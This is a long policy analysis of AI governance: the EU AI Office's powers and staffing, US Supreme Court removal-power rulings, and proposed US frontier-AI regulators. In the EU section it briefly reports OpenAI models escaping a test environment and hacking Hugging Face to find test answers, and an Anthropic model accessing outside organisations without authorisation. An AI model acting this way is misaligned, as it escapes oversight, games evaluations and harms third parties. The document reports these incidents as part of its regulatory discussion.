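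The Office also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel mostly advises, for example on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks. Its strongest tool is a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members (31 of the 60), according to Springlex's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

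An alert gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model but doesn't oblige it to act. Under the relevant article, reproduced in RGPD's *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The Commission can ignore an alert without giving reasons, although the panel must give reasons for raising one. To get documents from a company, the panel has to ask the Commission to request them.

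This makes the panel weaker than the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, whose conclusions the Commission can reject only with good reasons. Ignoring an alert that became public would still embarrass the Commission, especially if the accident the panel had warned about then happened.

### A small staff and its first cases

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of Parliament had warned in May that the Office's resources didn't match its tasks. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise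 general-purpose models by 2030.

Bruegel expects the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, to employ slightly more than 400 people, with half of them directly supervising 40 financial groups, about five supervisors per group. The AI Office, by comparison, has roughly one safety specialist for each company to which it sent questions in August 2026. The comparison is crude, since most of those companies probably don't make systemic-risk models, but a few are among the most technically advanced in the world.

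Before August, the Office depended on companies' goodwill to see their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The reported reason was that the invitation came at short notice. According to The Next Web, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to access some frontier models, including Mythos.

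In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Brando Benifei, who leads Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. It asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training methods, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions.

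The Office didn't write to every developer. Virkkunen said it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Relying on such dialogue saves effort, but a company on good terms with the Office may avoid a formal request.

In October, Virkkunen announced that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. The Commission had promised this order, with dialogue first and compulsion afterwards.

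Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own test. A request for information is the mildest formal power, and it doesn't mean the Office has found a breach.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which expanded the Office's job just as its powers began. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. (A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, built on a model.) The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

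So the Office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national regulator supervises a start-up's legal assistant that runs on OpenAI's model. As an exception, national authorities still supervise AI systems for some sensitive uses, including those in critical infrastructure and those that police forces and banks provide.

For the systems it supervises, the Office can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. It must give companies its preliminary findings before ruling against them, and publish its decisions. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Fines go to the EU budget, so the Office gains nothing by fining more.

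National regulators can ask the Office to look into one of these systems, such as a chatbot, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The Scientific Panel has no such right to an answer when it sends an alert about the underlying model.

The Omnibus also promises the Office "adequate resources", but sets no figure and leaves the funding subject to the normal budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but only after it has found a breach. The same law postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

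A less visible change removed national governments' vote on the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how makers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. The Commission could previously have given the code general validity through an implementing measure, on which a committee of national governments would have voted. It now assesses the code itself after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of national representatives. Legislators justified the change by arguing that the code has little legal effect.

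### Could an agency resist Washington?

In a March 2026 analysis, Bruegel asks whether the Commission can enforce digital rules against American companies while it depends on American goodwill in trade. The Commission shelved plans for a digital levy in 2021 under US pressure. In 2024 it dropped a requirement from a planned certificate for cloud services after the US threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts. In December 2025 the US imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had signed the decision creating the AI Office, though the US complaint was about social media and free speech. The US has openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for relief from its steel tariffs.

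The Commission might also err in the other direction and punish American companies to help European ones. Bruegel found that the words "protect European" appeared in the Commission's documents on digital policy about 4 times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This change in vocabulary may or may not have affected enforcement. Bruegel concedes that there is no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced these laws wrongly. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a case that the Commission never opens leaves little record.

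Bruegel uses a simple game to show how an agency could help. The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US decides whether to impose a tariff. If the EU enforces its rules, it gains B and the US loses L. In a trade war, the EU loses D₁ and the US loses D₂. Bruegel assumes that B is larger than L and that D₁ is larger than B, so enforcement isn't worth a trade war to the EU. The table adds illustrative numbers (B = 3, L = 2, D₁ = 5 and D₂ = 4) and lists the EU's result first in each cell.

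| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | B − D₁, −L − D₂ (−2, −6) | B, −L (3, −2) |
| EU doesn't enforce | −D₁, −D₂ (−5, −4) | 0, 0 |

If neither side can make threats, the EU enforces and the US imposes no tariff. Whatever the other side does, enforcing leaves the EU 3 better off and a tariff leaves the US 4 worse off.

Suppose the US can commit itself to a tariff whenever the EU enforces. The EU then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it gives in, so it gives in. Bruegel's solution is to hand enforcement to an agency that the Commission can't order to stop, which removes the option of giving in, the bottom row of the table. The US then gets −6 with the tariff and −2 without it, so it should abandon the tariff, and the EU's payoff returns to 3. This is the argument for an independent central bank, applied to pressure from abroad.

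In this argument, the agency's commitment to enforce never weakens, while the US abandons its commitment to retaliate, even though that commitment was firm enough to defeat the Commission. If the US kept its word, the EU would get −2, when it could have had 0 by yielding. Bruegel argues that the US couldn't sustain a policy that hurt it so much. With these numbers, the agency leaves the EU better off than yielding only if the chance of a lasting tariff is below 60% (B divided by D₁).

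Removing the bottom row also assumes that nobody can pressure the agency into dropping a case, but the result holds under a weaker assumption. Suppose the agency might give in, and the US has to carry out any threat that fails. With the numbers in the table, a threat is worth making only if the agency would give in more than two-thirds of the time. If a tariff cost the US 1 instead of 4, that threshold would fall to one-third. So if tariffs are expensive for the US, a fairly stubborn agency is enough to deter the threat.

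Washington could also go around the agency by threatening governments until the Council and Parliament weakened the law, which would restore the bottom row. Changing a law is slower and more public than dropping a case, but the Digital Omnibus took only about eight months from proposal to adoption. Independence doesn't stop the threats, either. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened retaliation when Ofcom, Britain's independent communications regulator, began investigating the social network X. Bruegel calls this threat empty because ministers don't control Ofcom's investigations. But ministers can ask Parliament to change the law that Ofcom enforces.

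### An agency for platforms first

Bruegel recommends an agency for only one of the three digital laws it examines:

| Law | What it regulates | Agency? | Bruegel's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and harmful content | Yes | Political pressure is greatest and the rules are fairly stable |
| Digital Markets Act | The market power of the largest technology companies | No | Enforcement overlaps with the Commission's work on competition |
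| AI Act | AI systems and models | Not yet | The rules still change quickly and the Commission needs the experts |

The new agency would resemble AMLA and have 200 to 250 staff for the 21 platforms and search engines then on the list. It could investigate and fine them on its own, while the Commission could keep deciding which platforms belong on the list. Bruegel thinks setting it up would take three to four years.

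Bruegel points out that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission was proposing amendments before the whole Act applied. If the experts moved to an agency, the Commission staff writing the next amendments would know less.

That reason for delay is sensible but not very strong. ESMA's staff work outside the Commission and still draft technical standards for it, so experts at an AI agency could help write rules too. Bruegel also judged the political pressure before the Commission could fine model providers. Now that the Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission is talking publicly about recalls, the AI Act may attract as much American hostility as the rules on online speech.

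Waiting for the 2029 assessment would also delay any new agency. If legislators chose to create one then, and it took as long to build as AMLA, it could hardly be fully operational before 2033.

### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk?

Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, raises a more basic objection, which applies even if enforcement stays inside the Commission. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission checks whether they have done enough. The protected interests include public security, public health and "society as a whole". Someone has to decide what these interests cover and how far to limit people's rights to protect them. Palumbo argues that these are political choices, which EU case law reserves to the legislature. One supporting case is the Court of Justice's 2012 ruling on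 sea patrols, which held that powers to stop people at sea needed a new law.

The objection is more convincing for some risks than for others. According to The Next Web, the risks that Commission guidance names include attacks with biological weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help make a pathogen, so the legislature has little to decide about the goal. People disagree much more about when persuasion becomes manipulation, and a rule against manipulation could also restrict legitimate political speech.

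Even for biological weapons, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much to give up to reduce it further. Computer science can't settle this, just as toxicology couldn't settle the equivalent question about bees.

The shorter list narrows the Commission's discretion in practice, but it doesn't fully answer Palumbo, because the legislature didn't write the guidance. The list isn't entirely stable either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear incidents and "threats to fundamental rights", the last of which could cover almost anything.

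The code of practice has similar limits. It sets out what the Commission expects of companies, and a judge could check a decision against it, which makes arbitrary treatment less likely. But companies don't have to sign the code, and under the Omnibus, following it creates no legal presumption of compliance. The code can make the Commission's choices more predictable, but it doesn't establish that the Commission was entitled to make them.

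The Commission's best defence is that deciding about one model is different from writing a general rule. The sea-patrol case concerned new powers for border guards across the EU. A decision that a particular model needs better protection against hackers applies existing law to specific facts, and judges can review the evidence. Palumbo's argument is therefore stronger against broad guidance on manipulation than against most individual decisions. A company facing a recall could raise that argument before the Court of Justice.

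Palumbo's objection would matter more if the EU later moved enforcement to an agency, because the Meroni doctrine allows agencies less discretion than the Commission. Bruegel considers the legal risk fairly low because it sees the AI Act mainly as a product-safety law, but admits that the systemic-risk duties may involve some discretion. An agency could probably check documents and test models without difficulty. Before letting it order a recall by itself, legislators would be safer specifying in the Act which harms count and how much risk is acceptable.

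## The United States: the president's power to remove regulators

EU legislators chose to put the AI Office inside the Commission and can reconsider after the 2029 assessment. The US Congress now has less choice. For about ninety years, it could forbid a president to dismiss a regulator's leaders over policy. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Constitution doesn't allow Congress to protect the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in this way. The same reasoning probably applies to most agencies with a similar structure.

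### The bargain of 1935

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners on staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. The law let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which did not include disagreement about policy.

It was doubtful from early on whether Congress could restrict a president in this way. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court let the president fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, and its reasoning suggested that he could fire any executive official. William Humphrey, a Republican former congressman, had joined the FTC in 1925. He called the commission "an instrument of oppression" and had close ties to lumber firms it had investigated. After the Democrats won the 1932 election, President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign, and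 fired him when he refused. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously sided with the executor. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress by filling in the details of laws and helped the courts by judging cases. On this view, the commission used none of the president's executive power, so he had no right to control it. This description was strained, because the FTC also brought charges against companies, but Congress relied on it. Within weeks, the House of Representatives added the same protection to a bill creating a labour relations board. Later laws gave it to the regulators of nuclear power and consumer products, among others.

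### From officer to president to people

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which left two of each. In March Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018, and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or wrongdoing and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because the 1935 precedent concerned the same statute.

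Chief Justice John Roberts began his argument for overruling that precedent with the Constitution's first sentence about the presidency, which gives "the executive Power" to one person. The president can't carry out every law alone, so officials do it for him. If they could use his power against his wishes, he would no longer be in charge, and voters could not fairly hold him responsible. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss them for any reason. He quoted James Madison, who in 1789 described a "chain of dependence" in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community.

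The Constitution doesn't mention the dismissal of officials except by impeachment, so much of the dispute is about history. In 1789 the first Congress debated who could remove the heads of the new departments and accepted that the president could. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argues that this settled whether the president had the power, not whether Congress could limit it. Roberts answers that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress can't limit it by statute.

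The ruling reaches far because the Supreme Court defined executive power broadly, as carrying out a law against private parties. The FTC does this when it writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies, including in a 2025 case that ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Under this definition, almost any regulator that can fine a firm or recall a product would be exercising executive power. Congress may still create an independent body that only investigates and reports to Congress.

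The justices left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court from removal. They also didn't decide whether it can protect "inferior officers", who work under an agency's leaders, or ordinary civil servants. This matters a good deal for technical regulation because the people who test a drug or inspect a reactor are seldom commissioners. Sotomayor thinks the majority's logic could apply to them too. If the chain must run down to the lowest officer, protecting a scientist would break it, just as protecting a commissioner does.

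### Gorsuch on experts, Sotomayor on balance

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the idea of neutral expertise. He traces it to Woodrow Wilson, a scholar of administration before he became president, and to the law professor James Landis. They wanted trained experts, shielded from politics, to make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law. Gorsuch argues that agencies never got these neutral experts. Politicians kept choosing the commissioners, and Humphrey seems to have got his job through party loyalty. Policymaking also nearly always requires choosing between competing values, even when technical experts do it.

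Humphrey was a protected official but no expert, and his case shows that job security doesn't supply expertise, which a law has to require separately. But he is one appointee from a century ago, and his case doesn't show that agencies under presidential control decide better. Gorsuch's point about values is harder to answer. Toxicologists face the same difficulty when they have to weigh bees against farm incomes. Gorsuch's point supports Tucker's view that legislators should settle such choices before they protect any official from removal.

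Gorsuch also worries that his own side has let the president use all of these agencies' powers together. Congress gave the agencies sweeping powers, perhaps because it believed that no president could command them. An out-of-favour company might now survive an investigation by the communications regulator and then face a hostile FTC rule. Congress could take the powers back, but the president can veto the law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

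Sotomayor accepts that officials should be responsive to the president, but she counts continuity and impartiality as constitutional values too. In her view, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had balanced these values, and the Court should have left that balance alone. Presidents could already influence the FTC considerably by naming its chair, filling vacancies and using the budget, and its priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

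She also argues that the other safeguards depend on job security. The party rule caps the seats that one party may hold, but it doesn't stop a president from firing everyone else. By June 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners. Roberts could reasonably ask, however, what would stop Congress from putting the environmental regulator or most of the Justice Department beyond a president's control. She answers that Congress had never done this in ninety years, and that courts could intervene if it interfered with the president's core duties. The history is reassuring, but her answer leaves the limit on Congress's power undefined.

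### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, by five votes to four, the justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 a housing official had accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" on social media and announced her dismissal days later. No president before him had tried to fire a Federal Reserve governor in the bank's 111 years.

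The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) decided the immediate dispute on procedural grounds. Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The Court held that this entitles a governor to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply before being dismissed. Trump's post dismissing Cook offered neither. She stays in office while the case continues, and Trump may try again to remove her using a proper procedure. He would have to show a serious fault that makes her unfit for office, because otherwise any mistake could become a pretext for installing a friendlier governor.

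The majority also held that the protection itself is constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition, dating from the First and Second Banks of the United States, of keeping monetary policy free of political interference. Congress chartered the two banks in 1791 and 1816, and both influenced the supply of money. Private stockholders chose most of their directors, and the president could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25.

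Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The Federal Reserve also regulates banks, and it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks very much like enforcing a law against private parties. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the early banks had no such role. Roberts conceded only that Congress might not be able to give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule.

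The Court's own account of the history contains a principle that could justify the exception. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. It then realised that it had to restrain itself by letting somebody else create money. Alexander Hamilton wanted bank directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which is the commitment argument that Kydland and Prescott made nearly two centuries later.

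But the commitment argument would also justify protecting other officials whenever politicians face a similar temptation, and the majority didn't go that far. It asked whether an institution has a predecessor from the founding era. That test protects the Federal Reserve but doesn't explain why money is special, and it would be very hard for a regulator of nuclear power or advanced AI to meet.

### Does one person to blame make officials accountable?

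The best argument for presidential control is that it makes clear whom to blame. Hamilton argued that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and the public can't tell who is at fault. Suppose the FTC ignores complaints about a fraud that goes on to ruin thousands of savers. Under the old law, the president could say he had no control over the commissioners, and the commissioners could say an earlier president had appointed most of them. Now that the president can replace the commissioners, he would have to explain why he hadn't.

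Humphrey's case also supports this argument. Voters had just turned out his party by a wide margin, and the 1935 ruling meant that an opponent of the new government's policy had a right to keep his seat for years. The Supreme Court adds that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to become more obedient to Congress. The legislators who told agency leaders "You belong to us" seem to have held the same view.

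The chain of accountability is weak between the president and the voters. Voters get one vote every four years on everything a president does, and the FTC alone enforces some 80 statutes. Someone who likes the president's tax policy but dislikes his handling of mergers can't vote on the two separately. A second-term president can't run again, and Trump was in his second term when he fired Slaughter. Voters can still punish his party, but its next candidate may have had nothing to do with the decision. The theory is weakest for decisions whose effects appear after an election, which are common in technical regulation.

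Dismissal at will also meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. It is a severe consequence, but the president needn't ask the official for an explanation first or give one afterwards. Trump's letter to Slaughter didn't name any decision she had got wrong. The old for-cause rule made dismissal a weaker threat, but it allowed a better debate about the official's conduct, because the president had to state a fault that the official could contest and a judge could check.

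The public doesn't seem to share the Court's theory, which eight of the nine justices, including Kagan and Sotomayor, had endorsed by 2024. In Feinstein's experiments, presidential control didn't make an agency seem more accountable. Participants read about a bank regulator considering one of two rules. One would have stopped banks from refusing loans to whole industries, such as gun makers, and the other would have tightened lending limits for banks that finance heavy polluters. Some participants read that this had happened under Trump, and others under Joe Biden. Feinstein deliberately left "accountable" undefined so that participants could apply their own idea of it.

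Feinstein argues that judges justify presidential control as a benefit to the people, so if the people don't notice the benefit, that counts against the judges' justification. He doesn't claim that ordinary people are better than judges at defining accountability.

But the experiments don't refute the argument about blame. The descriptions end before anybody knows whether the rule worked, and blame matters most after something has gone wrong. A closer test would examine whether voters punished presidents more for real failures at agencies the president controlled than for failures at agencies the president didn't control.

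Feinstein also points out that Congress, which passed the laws that protected commissioners, is elected too. When judges strike down such a law in the name of accountability, they overrule one elected branch to strengthen another. Voters may then know better whom to blame, but they lose a law that their representatives chose to pass.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways Congress could still limit a president's influence. It could require a quorum or a supermajority for agency decisions, add procedures that agencies must follow, require Senate confirmation for more posts, or narrow agencies' powers.

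The effect of firing commissioners would depend on the voting rules. Suppose a five-member commission has three members from the president's party, and the president fires the other two. If the law requires a quorum of four, or four votes in favour, the commission can't act until the Senate confirms a new member. But if the law only requires the votes of four-fifths of those present, the remaining three can act if they all agree.

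A quorum rule can stop an agency from acting, but it can't make the agency act. Where a firm needs permission before it sells a product, as with medicines, an agency without a quorum can't approve new products, so the president has a reason to nominate people the Senate will accept. Where a firm may sell until the agency objects, a president who wants no enforcement can prevent it by firing commissioners and leaving their seats empty. Congress would therefore have to decide who bears the burden of proof before it could know whether a quorum rule helps.

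Procedural rules are probably the safest option legally, because the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies make decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president can order a commissioner to approve a product, but the agency must still publish reasons, and a court can reject a decision that the evidence doesn't support. A duty to tell Congress why an official was fired might also be upheld, since it wouldn't prevent the dismissal, but the Court hasn't ruled on that.

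Senate confirmation limits whom the president can choose, but it is a weak check when the president's party controls the Senate and wants to avoid conflict with him. Giving agencies narrower powers leaves less for a president to misuse, but the president can veto a bill that narrows an existing agency's powers, as Gorsuch described. Congress has more leverage over a new agency, because a president who wants one has to accept the limits written into its statute.

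In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, although Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency. This makes it harder for an agency under presidential control to stretch an old statute, but it also gives more say to judges who may know little about the subject. The rule can also restrain presidents directly. In Cook's case, the Court relied on it to reject the argument that only the president may judge what counts as "cause".

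*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned how much power Congress may delegate. The communications regulator sets a levy on telephone companies to pay for services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and a private company helps calculate it. By six votes to three, the Court upheld the scheme because the statute gave the regulator enough guidance and the regulator kept the final decision. In *Meroni*, European judges had annulled a levy with some of the same features.

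Congress can therefore give an agency broad discretion, but it usually can't protect the agency's leaders from removal by the president. EU law is nearly the opposite, since the EU can protect an agency's leaders but can't give them broad discretion. Gorsuch, who dissented in the levy case, wants the Court to enforce stricter limits on delegation. If he persuades two more of his colleagues, Congress will face limits on the discretion it can give agencies as well as on the protection it can give their leaders.

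## Proposed designs for an AI regulator

The US government already restrains AI companies, although no agency has that job. In June 2026 it used export controls to block foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled two of them. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model before release because officials asked it to. Both companies called these moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Several plans for a regular procedure followed within weeks. Because of *Slaughter*, they have to be designed on the assumption that a president can dismiss whoever runs the procedure.

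### A five-member commission

The most traditional plan comes from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he proposes a commission of five members and a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. He doesn't say who would choose them, but the Constitution requires the president to appoint the heads of such an agency with the Senate's consent.

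The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write binding rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It would generally have to consider costs and benefits before making a rule, and courts could review its rules and fines. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in both classified and public versions.

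Sunstein leaves open whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether they should need a licence. The licence matters more, because requiring one would mean a company needed the commission's approval before releasing a model.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is the strict version of this design. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the commission, and licence holders' fees cover most of its budget. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and the law protects them from removal without cause. President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without stating a cause. That protection is probably void after *Slaughter*.

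Sunstein sees a good argument for making the AI commission independent, but doubts that Congress still has the power to do so. He suggests that the president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but he thinks it could still be important.

Watergate suggests how much protection such a promise gives. In 1973 Elliot Richardson, Nixon's nominee for attorney general, assured the Senate that he would not dismiss the special prosecutor except for extraordinary improprieties. When Nixon ordered the dismissal that October, Richardson resigned instead. Another official fired the prosecutor, and after a public outcry Nixon had to accept a new one within weeks. The promise made the dismissal very damaging to Nixon politically but didn't prevent it. A promise about AI commissioners would also not bind the next president, who would not have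 made it.

### An office inside the Commerce Department

The most detailed plan is a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to write and administer the rules. The sponsors' summary mentions no protection from dismissal, and in US law the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Commerce's other under secretaries need the Senate's approval and this one would not. It also expresses doubt that the office would have enough money. The bill provides for registration fees,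 but only to cover the cost of registering companies.

A company's duties would grow with its size:

- A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- If it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and had revenue above $50 million, it must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire a yearly auditor.
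- Once the spending reaches $10 billion and the revenue exceeds $5 billion, it must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which let a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations.

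The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. So a private verifier, hired by the company it is judging, would make the kind of comparison that Parliament had to make itself for the invented Pesticide Board. The Under Secretary would have to check that each verifier is independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would also have a strong reason to report problems, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the company had ignored the remedy.

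The verifiers would have no power to stop a model themselves. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what would happen instead:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Catastrophic means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
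2. The Secretary may order the company to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order expires after 45 days, and the company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

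A politician who takes expert advice would therefore still make the decision, as with Cruiser SB. Congress would receive every order, but if the Secretary ignored a verifier's warning, there would be no order to send.

Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a year-long violation would cost up to $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3%. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be ten times as high, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

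The bill's timetable is another weak point. The largest companies would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to do the work, so an Under Secretary who licensed nobody could postpone the assessments indefinitely. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that the government should do such checks first, because no independent market for them exists yet, and gradually hand them over to private firms it has approved.

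Some of these details may change. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Plans without a bill

Other members of Congress have published less. According to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on how the final text defines "unsafe", the power to block models could go much further than the FRONTIER Act, which allows an order only when a catastrophe is imminent.

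By early October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had published a framework for frontier AI. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework would help only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

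The sponsors of a framework or an outline can still change who appoints, dismisses and funds the regulator. They have little time, though, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

### A brokers' watchdog for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokers' fees, regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion ends their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

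Member firms elect some of FINRA's governors and the board picks the others. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. The SEC can remove a governor only for faults such as wilfully abusing the position, so FINRA's governors formally have more job security than the SEC's own commissioners now do.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved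 effective.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards, since banks worry about what hackers could do with the models. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal, it was still unclear how the body would be funded, what tests it would run and what the SEC's exact role would be.

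The experts at the Council on Foreign Relations accept the general form but would divide the money differently. They want only neutral, non-industry funds to pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and industry money to pay for shared testing equipment. They also warn that FINRA's majority of outside governors doesn't fully solve the problem, because those governors can acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

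### Institutes that can only ask

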